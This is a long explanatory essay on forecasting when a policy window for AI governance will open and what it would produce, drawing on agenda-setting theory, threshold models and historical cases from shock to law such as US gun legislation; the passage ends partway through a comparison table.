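# Forecasting when a window for AI governance will open, and what it will produce, from indicators available in quiet periods

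## What a policy window is and what there is to forecast

A policy window is a limited period in which a major policy change becomes politically possible, whether or not a law results. The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the idea its standard form in a 1984 book on how subjects reach the federal agenda. Policy scholars have since used it to explain why governments often leave a subject alone for years, then rewrite the rules on it in months. The years before a window are a quiet period, in which people may debate the subject, even loudly, but binding policy changes little. Most of the work of preparing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), or preparing to resist them, happens in quiet periods, so the people doing it have to guess when the next window will open and what it will make possible.

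One example is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that less than a year later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which sent large sums into American education, and that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled from its level before the launch. Bills for federal aid to education had repeatedly failed in Congress over the preceding decade. For some months after the launch, opponents of federal money for schools found it very hard to vote no, even though the satellite had not changed the state of American mathematics teaching.

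Kingdon's explanation has three streams, described in *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). In the problem stream, issues compete for attention, which shifts abruptly, often after a focusing event (a sudden, visible, harmful event that makes the public and officials notice a problem). In the policy stream, specialists circulate, criticise and trim proposals, often for years, until the remaining ones look workable, affordable and tolerable to elected politicians. The politics stream covers whether people in office have the motive and opportunity to act, which can change with the national mood, pressure from interest groups or an election. A window is open while the three streams coincide. Because attention shifts quickly and proposals develop slowly, someone usually has to write the proposal before the event that makes politicians want it.

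An open policy window often doesn't lead to a law. Cairney and Zahariadis argue that many windows open but most close before anyone has exploited them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also treats formal adoption as a separate step, in which one idea beats its competitors and becomes public policy. American gun control is an example. According to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, support for stricter laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, and universal background checks have polled above 90%, yet public interest generally fades within a month, and so does the pressure on legislators. This happened repeatedly, but in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed nineteen children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest gun law without universal background checks. A forecaster would therefore have been wrong to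 expect a law after every shooting or to rule one out entirely.

In December 2026, the United States has no federal statute that puts safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, only a patchwork of state laws. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that patchwork to outlast November's midterm elections even if a federal standard follows. The European Union has a binding statute, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. No worldwide treaty limits what developers may build. "Quiet" therefore describes Washington and the international level better than it describes Brussels, where the next window would bring amendments to an existing law.

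### Four questions in place of one

The question "When will the window open?" combines several forecasts, and a person can get one right and the others badly wrong.

One thing to forecast is whether a window will open by a stated date. Some openings are scheduled. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, which summarises Kingdon for campaigners, lists a change of administration or parliament as one cause of a window, along with a new problem and a shift in the national mood. A new US Congress sits in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, and people can plan around that date. Other openings, such as those caused by an accident, can't be dated in advance. The two kinds need different forecasting methods, and if a forecaster combines them without saying so, the forecast is hard to correct later.

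Commons Library lists several ways for a policy window to close: the problem seems fixed, people conclude that nothing is going to happen, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal stands out from the rest. The length of a window matters because legislatures are slow and set their own schedules, so a six-week window can fall entirely within a recess. When the heads of AI companies issued a series of grim warnings in September 2026, some members of Congress felt a new urgency, but NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) noted that most of them were leaving town that same week until after the election.

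A forecast also has to cover which body will act, because attention to a problem in Washington can lead to action outside Congress. The textbook chapter describes how public anger in 2018 over the separation of migrant children from their parents led to an executive order by the president. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the government's prosecution of Robert Morris, who wrote a damaging computer worm in the early days of the internet, as an example of how oversight falls largely to the courts, applying existing law, when formal rules are unclear or undeveloped. State legislatures, regulators and foreign governments can also act, so a forecaster who watches only Congress could record "no window" in a year when the rules changed considerably.

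A forecast also has to cover what policymakers adopt. This includes the instrument (a statute, an order or a voluntary standard) and the direction, since a window can loosen rules as well as tighten them. One bill can do both. A proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that the bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years (preemption). If it passed, residents of states with strong rules might have weaker protection than before, while residents of states with no rules would gain some. "Congress regulates AI" would be a true description of that outcome, but it would leave out both effects.

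A window's shape consists of its length, the body that acts, the instrument and the direction. Forecasts of shape are conditional because they give the chance of an outcome if a window opens. They are easily confused with forecasts of whether one will open. Someone who thinks a federal testing law is unlikely may mean that Congress will not act, or that it will act but choose something else, and these two beliefs call for quite different preparations.

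### Making "a window opens" checkable

*The California Report* said in June 2025 that there was "currently a window" for policy on frontier AI (the usual name for the most capable models) and that it might not stay open. That was a sensible thing to tell legislators, but it fails as a forecast because no later event could have shown it to be wrong. Work meant as forecasting can have the same problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) asked a panel of experts to assess statements about the future of European AI governance, including one that "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist by the end of the decade. Most of the panel thought this highly desirable but considerably less probable. Their answers show what they believed, but the forecast would be hard to check, because two people could agree on every fact about the world in 2030 and still disagree about whether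 the instruments were robust.

The academic literature has no ready-made test for whether a policy window has opened. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles between 2014 and 2022 that applied Kingdon's framework, and they report the long-standing criticism that analysts use the same terms without shared definitions and measure the key concepts inconsistently. Historians can work despite this because they usually know whether a law passed and can look for the window that preceded it. Forecasters don't yet know the outcome, so they need an event in the public record that will either have happened by a set date or not.

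For the United States, three candidates of rising strictness are:

1. **Committee vote.** A committee of the House or Senate votes to send forward a bill that puts duties on developers of the most capable AI models.
2. **Chamber passage.** The full House or the full Senate passes such a bill.
3. **Statute in force.** Such duties stand in a federal law, and at least one of them has begun to bind.

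Whether a window opened in summer 2026 depends on which event counts as an opening. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 17 September 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, so a forecaster waiting for the House to pass a bill would have recorded no opening. A forecaster who counted any committee vote on AI would have recorded one that summer, or even earlier. The Republican senator John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already got an AI bill out of committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025 without passing it.

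Even the committee test needs tighter wording. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would put the federal AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill concerns an office whose work bears on the most capable models, rather than a duty on the companies that build them, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it counts as a bill for those models. They should settle this before the vote, because afterwards they will all have forecasts to defend. The wording also matters for a test based on passage. NPR found protections for children to be one possible area of common ground in Congress, so the AI law most likely to pass may be about chatbots and minors. That would count as an opening under "Congress passes an AI law" but would change little for frontier developers.

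Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, points out that any AI bill the incoming Congress writes has to survive a veto from an administration that wants light-touch regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and hopes the veto threat will produce a light-touch compromise, but the constraint holds even if it doesn't. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so the midterm result should raise the estimate for chamber passage a good deal and the estimate for a statute much less. With invented numbers for the 2027 to 2029 Congress, a forecaster could coherently give 90% to a committee vote, 60% to passage by one chamber and 15% to a statute in force. People could loosely call any of these three "the chance that a window opens".

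The probabilities may not fall in that order, even though a bill normally passes committee, then a chamber, and then goes to the president. Cairney and Zahariadis note that participants can attach a favoured proposal to another bill already in progress, so in the United States an AI clause could become law inside, say, the annual defence bill without any committee having voted on it as a separate measure. The definitions should therefore cover the text of the duties whichever bill contains it. The third definition also needs its requirement that a duty has "begun to bind", since laws often take effect in stages, as the AI Act has, and years can pass between signature and the first obligation.

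Each of these events is only imperfect evidence of a window. Committees approve bills in quiet periods too, so the committee test will produce false positives. Chamber passage is better evidence because leaders have to use scarce floor time on it, but a majority facing a hostile president may pass a bill mainly to have something to campaign on. The statute test avoids both problems but has a worse one for anyone trying to prepare, because the window may have closed a year before the test comes out positive. It also misses every window that closed without a new law. The practical answer is to keep a separate forecast for each test and say each time which one is meant.

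### The forecaster's vocabulary

A forecaster takes a starting probability from a set of past cases, called the reference class. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. If a river has flooded a town in five of the last fifty springs, those fifty springs are the reference class and the base rate is 10%. But if engineers built a dam upstream twenty years ago, only the springs since then are a fair comparison, and the base rate may drop to almost nothing. Choosing the reference class is therefore harder than calculating the base rate. It is harder still for AI law, because there is no agreement on whether AI most resembles nuclear power, medicines, finance or the internet.

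A hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. For an old boiler, it is the chance of a breakdown this winter, given that the boiler has survived every earlier one. A boiler's hazard rate rises with age, but other hazard rates stay flat or fall over time. We need evidence to tell which pattern holds for a quiet period in policy. People often feel that a law is "overdue", which implicitly assumes that its chance of passing rises the longer the quiet period lasts.

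A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to move before an event. The textbook chapter gives the example of foreclosures, which analysts saw rising alarmingly before the 2008 recession. Unemployment rose mostly after the recession had begun. The chapter adds that officials ignore many such movements. An indicator that gives good warning of trouble may therefore still be a poor predictor of legislation, which is what matters for forecasting a policy window.

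A trigger condition is an observable state of affairs, fixed in advance, that commits someone to revise a forecast or begin an action. For example, a forecaster might commit to redoing all three estimates within a week if the leaders of either chamber schedule a floor vote on a frontier AI bill. Fixing the condition in advance matters because, after two or three uneventful years, almost any single development looks like more noise, and the person watching has usually stopped checking every day.

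## Theories of why policy stands still and then moves quickly

Anyone who picks an indicator to watch during a quiet period relies on a theory of why policy isn't changing. It makes sense to count incidents if legislators are waiting for a problem they can't ignore, or drafted bills if they are waiting for a workable proposal. Scholars have developed several such theories, which differ on how much anyone can predict about a window before it opens.

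### How the streams join

In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Most of the time at least one of them is missing, so policy doesn't change. For example, specialists may have a bill that nobody in office wants, or voters may be alarmed about a problem for which nobody has a credible remedy.

Someone has to join the streams together, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are advocates, inside or outside government, who put time, money or reputation behind a proposal and wait for a chance to attach it to a problem politicians want to fix. Their next step depends on why the window opened. If a new problem has caught officials' attention, they look for a solution, and an entrepreneur with a finished draft has a large advantage over one who needs six months to write it. After an election changes who holds office, the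 new officeholders usually arrive with solutions they already like and look for problems that justify them.

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, treats the opening of a window as a further requirement, distinct from joining the streams. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance that a window opens separately from the chance that somebody is ready to use it.

Readiness is easier to observe. Bills, hearings, the names of their backers, retirements and the balance of seats are all public. Statistics and incident reports partly show the state of the problem stream, but nobody can know beforehand which event officials will treat as proof of a problem.

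Kingdon's theory can fit any outcome, which is a bigger problem in forecasting than in history. If a law passes, the analyst concludes that the streams joined, and if it fails, that one of them was missing. A forecaster can limit this problem by writing down in advance which streams look ready and what would count as a change in each.

### Scheduled and unscheduled openings

Kingdon noticed that some windows open on a schedule, such as when a law comes up for renewal, and that others follow a plane crash or an unexpected election result. He thought regular cycles accounted for many windows, but he wrote of both kinds that "open windows are small and scarce". Howlett identified four types of window in Kingdon's work and looked for each in the record of the Canadian federal parliament from 1977 to 1992.

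The study tracked monthly mentions of six subjects: Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, capital punishment, acid rain and nuclear power. Howlett compared the mentions with press coverage, crime, unemployment and the political calendar. The calendar included throne speeches, in which a Canadian government sets out its programme at the start of a session, and first ministers' conferences, at which the prime minister meets the provincial premiers.

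| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett looked for | What turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Elections, budgets and other scheduled events | Mentions that move with the political calendar | All six subjects moved with throne speeches, five with budgets, four with first ministers' conferences |
| Spillover | A related subject already under debate | Paired subjects that rise in the same month | Strong for Native affairs and the constitution (correlation 0.52), weak for acid rain and nuclear power (0.10), absent for drugs and capital punishment |
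| Discretionary | A politician's choice to take up a public concern | Press coverage, crime or unemployment that rises before mentions do | Clear only for capital punishment, where the press led by two months; a weak link between crime and drugs |
| Random | An accident or crisis | Mentions with no regular cycle | None: all six subjects had cycles |

Types of window governed more closely by an institution's schedule appeared more often. Mentions of the six subjects combined also rose before elections and again just after them.

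This is decent evidence that the calendar shapes what politicians talk about, though the individual correlations were mostly small (between 0.12 and 0.22 for throne speeches). It is weak evidence against accidents opening windows, because Howlett tested for random windows by checking whether a subject's whole sixteen-year record looked like noise. A parliament that sits on a timetable gives every subject some rhythm, and one burst of debate after an accident wouldn't remove it. Howlett cautions that six cases are few and that random windows may exist in other areas. The study also measured only talk, and a subject can come up in parliament every autumn for a decade without a law being passed.

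For AI, the most useful openings are those that a forecaster can date. Expiring laws are the easiest to date. If Congress passed the Obernolte–Trahan bill, for example, its three-year override of state laws would end at a known time, and Congress would have to decide again. Annual bills such as the defence authorisation also follow a schedule. Spillover from related subjects is harder to date, but forecasters can watch those subjects for signs of it. A debate about children and chatbots could also lead to duties on frontier developers, even in a year when nobody had planned such legislation.

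### Friction, and why large changes are commoner than they look

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a different explanation, punctuated equilibrium. They borrowed the name from a theory in palaeontology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Howlett and Cashore (2007) trace the policy theory to the pair's 1991 work, and Baumgartner and Jones set it out fully in their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*.

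The theory begins with a small group of agencies, committees, companies and specialists who handle a subject while everyone else leaves them to it. They share a view of the subject (for example, "nuclear power means cheap electricity"), and outsiders who accept that view have little reason to interfere. Complaints lead to small adjustments. Leaders at the top of government can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they don't respond to most signs of trouble.

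Then the shared understanding of the issue changes, or people who have been losing the argument find another body that will hear them, such as a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. Newcomers join in, and each one makes the subject more newsworthy, which attracts more of them. The process that had damped every push for change now amplifies it, and policy changes a lot in a short time.

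Friction is whatever makes it hard for a government to respond to a signal. Some of it is institutional, such as two chambers, committee queues, supermajorities and vetoes, and some is mental, since officials are busy and stick with familiar ideas. Suppose the gap between a problem and the policy on it grows by one unit a year. A government without friction would change policy by one unit a year, while one that acts only when the gap reaches ten would do nothing for a decade and then have ten units to make up. It may well over-correct, perhaps by moving fifteen units, because alarmed officials concentrate on the one danger in front of them and give it too much weight.

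Budgets offer a way to test this, because governments produce them every year and express them in numbers. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, collected yearly changes in spending by category for national and lower-level governments in several Western democracies, and plotted how often changes of each size occurred. The plot had a tall, narrow peak near zero, thin shoulders and fat tails, meaning that most categories barely changed in a typical year, moderate changes were rarer than in a normal distribution (a bell curve), and very large changes were much more common. We would expect the plot to resemble a normal distribution if governments adjusted spending in proportion to many small, independent pressures.

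The shape fitted a power function, in which the frequency of a change falls as a fixed power of its size. If that power is two, for example, each doubling in size cuts the frequency to a quarter, so changes of 40% are a quarter as common as changes of 20%. In a bell curve, each further doubling cuts the frequency by a much larger factor than the one before, so big changes soon become practically impossible.

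A hypothetical example shows how badly a normal distribution can mislead. Suppose that 95% of years are quiet for a spending programme, with annual changes that have a standard deviation of 3%, and 5% are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 30%. The standard deviation over the whole record is about 7.3%. An analyst who fitted a normal distribution with that figure would be averaging two kinds of year, and would expect a change of more than 30% about once in 24,000 years, when the true frequency is about once in 63. The analyst would also expect changes of under 3% in about a third of years, when they occur in about two thirds.

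Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the pattern in both parliamentary and presidential systems, though it was weaker in local than in national government. Countries whose institutions made decisions harder to reach tended to have more extreme distributions. This last result most supports the theory, because a fat-tailed distribution alone could have other causes, such as wars. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) examined American federal spending from 1791 to 2010 and found three periods in which it grew at a steady rate, with each year's budget building on the last. Wars or economic collapse marked the breaks between these periods.

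This evidence has two limits as a basis for forecasting AI law. Spending can change by any amount, whereas a statute either passes or doesn't. The plot of changes also leaves out dates, so shuffling the years at random would not alter it. It supports giving a large change much better odds than a calm recent record suggests, but it doesn't indicate which year to expect that change in.

Baumgartner and Jones's account still offers some signs that a subject is getting closer to a break: unanswered complaints are piling up, people have started to describe the subject in new terms, or bodies outside the usual circle have begun to act. American AI policy has shown some of this outside action, with states legislating while Congress did not. But no one can tell in advance how much pressure it would take to make Congress act.

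### Hidden thresholds

Friction explains why an institution might fail to act under growing pressure. Sociologists have a separate explanation, from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), in which the pressure itself is hard to see. Granovetter used riots as the main example but stressed that the model fits any yes-or-no decision in which people first look at what others do, such as whether to strike, vote or leave a dull lecture.

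Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 80 will wait until 80 others have acted.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the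 second, though the crowds differ only by one point in one person's threshold.

Each person joins in the round after turnout reaches their threshold. If r(t) is the share of the crowd who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The crowd stops growing when F(r(t)) = r(t), because everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined.

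The result also holds without the artificial row of thresholds from 0 to 99. Granovetter gave the 100 people normally distributed thresholds with an average of 25 and varied only how spread out they were. As the standard deviation increased, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Because the average threshold stayed the same, measuring the crowd's average attitude would not have revealed the change. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 gathering at random from a city with an even spread of thresholds. About 37% of those crowds would contain no one willing to go first, and a further 14% would contain one such person but nobody who would join a lone rioter. Just over half would therefore end with one rioter or none, while others drawn from the same population would end in a full riot.

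The economist Timur Kuran used this kind of model to explain why revolutions surprise people. Kuran (1989) argued that a government people hate in private may keep wide public support because no one wants to be the first to speak, so it can look unshakeable when a minor shock would bring it down. The revolutions in Eastern Europe followed within the year. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Once enough of them lost their fear, open opposition grew explosively. Afterwards the causes looked obvious, because people now described long-standing grievances they had previously hidden.

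Legislators in a democracy fear party leaders, donors and primary challengers, so some who would vote for a frontier AI bill may not say so until colleagues have. Two sessions of Congress could then have the same number of declared supporters, the same polls and the same speeches, yet only one might pass a law, because it had a member willing to declare support after just one colleague had. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that support is lacking, and a sudden law is weak evidence that support had been overwhelming. A forecaster who sees two nearly identical quiet periods should give both outcomes substantial probability in each.

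This unpredictability depends partly on how strictly people follow their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, pointed out that people in Granovetter's model always act as soon as their threshold is met and never before. In simulated crowds of such people at the critical spread of 12.2, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. When Macy and Evtushenko let people act out of turn, or fail to act, around 3% of the time, the cascades came to include everybody within about 25 rounds, because someone would eventually fill the gap by accident. In crowds of 1,000 this took about ten rounds, while crowds of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before. Where too few people were willing to start, someone could also start a cascade by chance, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation.

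These simulations use no data from real crowds and assume that everyone can see what everyone else is doing. Even so, they suggest that forecasters need different evidence for the public than for small groups of decision-makers. A shift in mass opinion may follow the average level of concern reasonably well, and polls measure that. A committee chair and a handful of party leaders are more like the crowd of ten. If a few people control whether a bill reaches the floor, their private views are more useful to know than the results of another national poll.

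### Jumps after warning shots, or steady persuasion

People who want rules for advanced AI disagree about which of these theories to plan around. Some expect little to happen until a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe that might move governments to act. Others think that waiting for one is a mistake and that laws will come from years of ordinary persuasion.

The argument that policy moves in jumps starts from legislatures' limited attention. Legislators can always put off a warning that AI may become dangerous while they deal with wars, prices and a funding deadline, but they can't put off a visible disaster. The budget record is consistent with this, and so are some early AI rules. Stix and Maas (2021) observed in *Bridging the Gap* that high-profile incidents of discrimination, surveillance and opacity had driven policy shifts. They cited the pushback against a British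 algorithm for selecting visa applicants, a law on AI in job interviews and California's requirement that bots identify themselves. If change comes this way, it makes sense to have drafts finished, relationships in place and credibility intact when an opportunity arises. These examples are modest, though, and concern harms that people could readily connect with the software that caused them.

The other side disputes that connection most strongly. It argues that people have to interpret an event before it can serve as a warning. In a near miss nothing terrible has happened, so one person concludes that disaster was close and another that the safeguards held. A senator's conclusion depends largely on what the senator already believed. On this view, persuasion has to start before the event, because it determines whether the event becomes a political shock at all. Repeated small alarms may even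 make things worse, as people get used to them.

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht accepts that shocks can open windows but thinks it risky to count on them, because they may not come. If safeguards stop amateurs from misusing AI, small harms will be scarce, and the first harm to get through may be very large and caused by a determined group. Job losses could spread too gradually to make headlines. A shock may also come without anyone recognising AI's role in time. An AI-assisted cyberattack would look much like the work of skilled criminals, the power cuts would come long before anyone could explain how the attackers did it, and officials would respond by tightening rules on network security. Leicht thinks the window is open only around the time of the harm, so an inquiry that traced the cause to AI a year later would come too late.

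Even a shock that everyone blames on AI may draw attention to problems other than catastrophic risk. A deepfake that starts a market panic would produce rules about deepfakes, and a wave of redundancies would bring unions and employers into policy talks ahead of anyone who works on catastrophic risk. Leicht expects the first such event to matter most, since parties will then take positions that later events do little to shift. Stix and Maas had a related worry in 2021, that the way people frame AI would become fixed and leave less room for persuasion.

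Leicht's claim that near misses have almost no political effect now looks too strong. In September 2026, warnings alone from the heads of AI companies created a sense of urgency among some members of Congress. But both sides would expect that kind of urgency to fade.

Thresholds resolve much of the disagreement. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, persuading someone to lower their threshold from 60 to 59 has no visible effect, but persuading one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to lower it to 1 increases the number of rioters from one to 100. Persuasion can therefore be steady while its results come suddenly, so years without a law don't show that it is failing. A law that follows a disaster may also have causes other than the disaster.

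Researchers still dispute whether the response to a shock depends mainly on the size of the shock or on the groundwork laid before it. If size matters more, similar disasters should produce similar laws, even in places with very different histories of debate. If groundwork matters more, the same event should produce a law in one country and little response in another, depending on who had already been making the case there. Kingdon stresses the need for a ready proposal, so his account explains the content of a law mainly by groundwork and its timing by events.

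### Dates and rates

None of these theories is enough to predict when policy will change. Granovetter's cascades run in rounds, but a round could be an hour in a public square or a session of Congress. Howlett's routine windows open on known dates, but the dates don't show how likely anyone is to use them. Friction would make a law likelier with every year of delay only if pressure kept accumulating, and sometimes the problem shrinks, people adapt to it, or companies fix enough of it themselves.

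Suppose that shocks capable of opening a window arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that a share p of them actually open one. The chance of at least one such window in a year is 1 − e^(−λp), where e is about 2.718. To use invented numbers, if a shock comes every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and one in five opens a window (p = 0.2), the chance is about 10%. If groundwork raised p to 0.6 and shocks came no more often, the chance would be about 26%. There are theoretical reasons to think that p depends on ready proposals, hidden support and institutional friction, but estimating either λ or p requires counting what happened after earlier shocks.

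## What past crises show about the time from shock to law

The table below measures the time from shock to law. The count starts on the day of the event or, for a crisis that built up slowly, on the day it became impossible to ignore (such as the day the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy). It ends when a president signs a federal statute or governments adopt a treaty.

| Shock | What followed | Months | Draft beforehand? |
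|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, kills more than 100 Americans (October 1937) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 25 June 1938 | 8 | Yes, before Congress since 1933 |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion (26 April 1986) | Conventions on early notification and on assistance, 26 September 1986 | 5 | Partly: voluntary guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill (24 March 1989) | Oil Pollution Act, 18 August 1990 | 17 | Yes, bills since the 1970s |
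| September 11 attacks (2001) | Patriot Act, 26 October 2001 | 1.5 | Partly: powers Congress had earlier declined to grant |
| Enron's bankruptcy (2 December 2001) | Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, 30 July 2002 | 8 | Partly: proposals on auditors' independence |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy (15 September 2008) | Dodd-Frank Act on finance, 21 July 2010 | 22 | Mostly not |
| Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion (20 April 2010) | No statute on drilling safety | None | Partly: an oil-leasing bill of 2009 |
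| Fukushima nuclear accident (11 March 2011) | No new treaty | None | No |
| Sandy Hook school shooting (14 December 2012) | No federal statute | None | Yes, on background checks and assault weapons |
| Uvalde school shooting (24 May 2022) | Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, 25 June 2022 | 1 | Partly: pieces under discussion since 2021 |

Seven of the ten shocks led to a statute or treaty, after a median wait of 8 months. If we treat the other three as having longer waits than any of the seven, the median for all ten lies between 8 and 17 months. Neither figure is much use for planning, because the slowest of the seven took about 20 times as long as the quickest.

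Some of the delays also depend heavily on which event is counted as the shock. After Enron collapsed, the House passed a bill on company accounts in April 2002, but the full Senate voted only after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted in June that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. President George W. Bush signed the law five weeks after the admission. Counting from WorldCom's admission instead of Enron's collapse shortens the delay from eight months to about one.

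The oil law took 17 months even though Congress had been considering bills on the subject since the 1970s. The two chambers had long disagreed about whether federal law should override state rules on who pays for a spill, a dispute similar to the current one over AI. The Exxon Valdez spill made further delay hard to defend, but members still had to settle the disagreement, and they eventually left the state rules in place.

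A table of statutes omits action by bodies other than the legislature. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven workers, the House passed a bill on offshore drilling, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department used its existing powers to issue binding rules on well safety in October 2010, six months after the explosion.

The same shock can also lead to laws at very different speeds. Congress widened surveillance powers 45 days after September 11 but took more than three years, until December 2004, to reorganise the intelligence agencies. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes some of the preparation for the second law. The Markle Foundation, which Baird used to run, convened a task force in April 2002. Within six months it had a blueprint for sharing information between agencies, and the 9/11 Commission later took up its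 ideas. This is a participant's account, written to argue for a similar commission on AI, but the dates show that a second law can come long after the first rush of activity has ended.

### Which disasters get attention

Before a shock can produce a law, it has to hold legislators' attention. Birkland's 1997 book on focusing events, *After Disaster*, compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. In its model, as described in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, attention to a disaster depends on media coverage, damage and deaths, how widely the harm spreads, how many groups mobilise to talk about it, and the tone of what they say about existing policy.

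The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because, according to the slides, there is more politics in earthquakes. Testimony to Congress shows the difference. At hearings about a particular earthquake, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief. At hearings about earthquakes in general, they talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal effort to understand earthquakes and limit their damage. At both kinds of hearing on hurricanes, witnesses talked mainly about relief.

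Birkland's explanation is that seismologists and engineers formed an organised community with a programme to defend, and they kept pressing for it between earthquakes. No comparable group existed for hurricanes. If nobody brings a prevention plan to the hearing, the easy response to a disaster is to pay for repairs, which members of Congress can do without changing any rules.

Nuclear accidents are a harder case, because supporters and opponents of nuclear power are both organised. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania in 1979, caused no immediate deaths and released very little radiation. As with other near misses, each side could claim it as evidence for its own view. Many AI incidents, including those of 2026, are similarly open to argument.

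The number and strength of organised groups are therefore worth measuring in a quiet period. But Birkland's evidence, like Howlett's, is mostly about attention rather than laws.

### American gun law, 1994 to 2022

Few subjects have had as much attention as guns with as little federal legislation. Congress required background checks on buyers at licensed dealers in 1993 and banned some assault weapons in 1994, then passed no major gun-control law until 2022. It passed smaller laws in between. One in January 2008, after a massacre at Virginia Tech, improved the records that dealers check, and another in March 2018, five weeks after a shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, improved them further. Whether a forecaster should classify those years as quiet depends on whether laws this small count.

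Polls were the most obvious indicator to watch but among the least useful for timing, because support for stricter gun laws was high nearly every year. Seppälä (2026), in *Persisting in Paradox*, a dissertation on the movement against gun violence, reports that 78% of Gallup's respondents wanted stricter gun laws in the 1990s and 2% wanted looser ones. More than 80% consistently favoured some specific measures, such as background checks on all sales.

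The National Rifle Association (NRA) had far more members than any reform group. In WGBH's *The Blueprint for Social Movements* (2018), the Georgetown University researcher Leslie Crutchfield puts the NRA's membership at around 5 million in 2012 and that of the largest reform group, the Brady Campaign, at around 400,000. Reformers drew about half a million people to the Million Mom March in May 2000, but the organisers couldn't sustain it and merged with the Brady Campaign a year later. By then George W. Bush was president, and after September 11 the "war on terror" pushed other subjects off the agenda. Seppälä treats this as the closing of a window, so a shock on one subject can end the chances of reform on another.

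In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main federal public health agency, from using its funds to promote gun control. The vague wording discouraged much of the research on gun deaths until Congress clarified it in 2018. A forecaster who relied on federal studies to follow the problem would have had less evidence because opponents of gun control had already won a vote in Congress.

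In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The country had just re-elected a Democratic president, Democrats held the Senate, and public support for universal background checks was at 90%. Four months later, on 17 April 2013, a compromise on background checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. ProPublica's record of the vote shows four Republicans in favour and five Democrats against. One of the five was the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, who according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) switched only so that he could bring the measure back. The Opportunity Agenda's *Gun Politics and Narrative Shift* reports that the NRA had emailed every senator to warn that it would count a yes vote against them in its ratings. Even if the Senate had passed the bill, it would still have needed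 to pass the Republican-controlled House.

Reformers turned to the states. Good Morning America, citing a count by the advocacy group Giffords Law Center, reported that states passed 210 laws tightening gun rules in the five years after Sandy Hook. Giffords' *Ten Years of Courage* adds that many states with weak laws weakened them further in the decade after the shooting.

By the spring of 2022 a good deal had changed, and most of it was on the public record.

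| What one could measure | Around Sandy Hook | Around Uvalde |
|---|---|---|
| Support for background checks on all sales | About 90% | 89% |
| Largest reform group | Brady Campaign, about 400,000 members | Everytown, nearly 10 million supporters by its own count |
| Reform group's yearly revenue | $7 million (Brady, 2004) | $52 million (Everytown, 2014) |
| The NRA | About 5 million members | Losing fees and donations after a corruption scandal |
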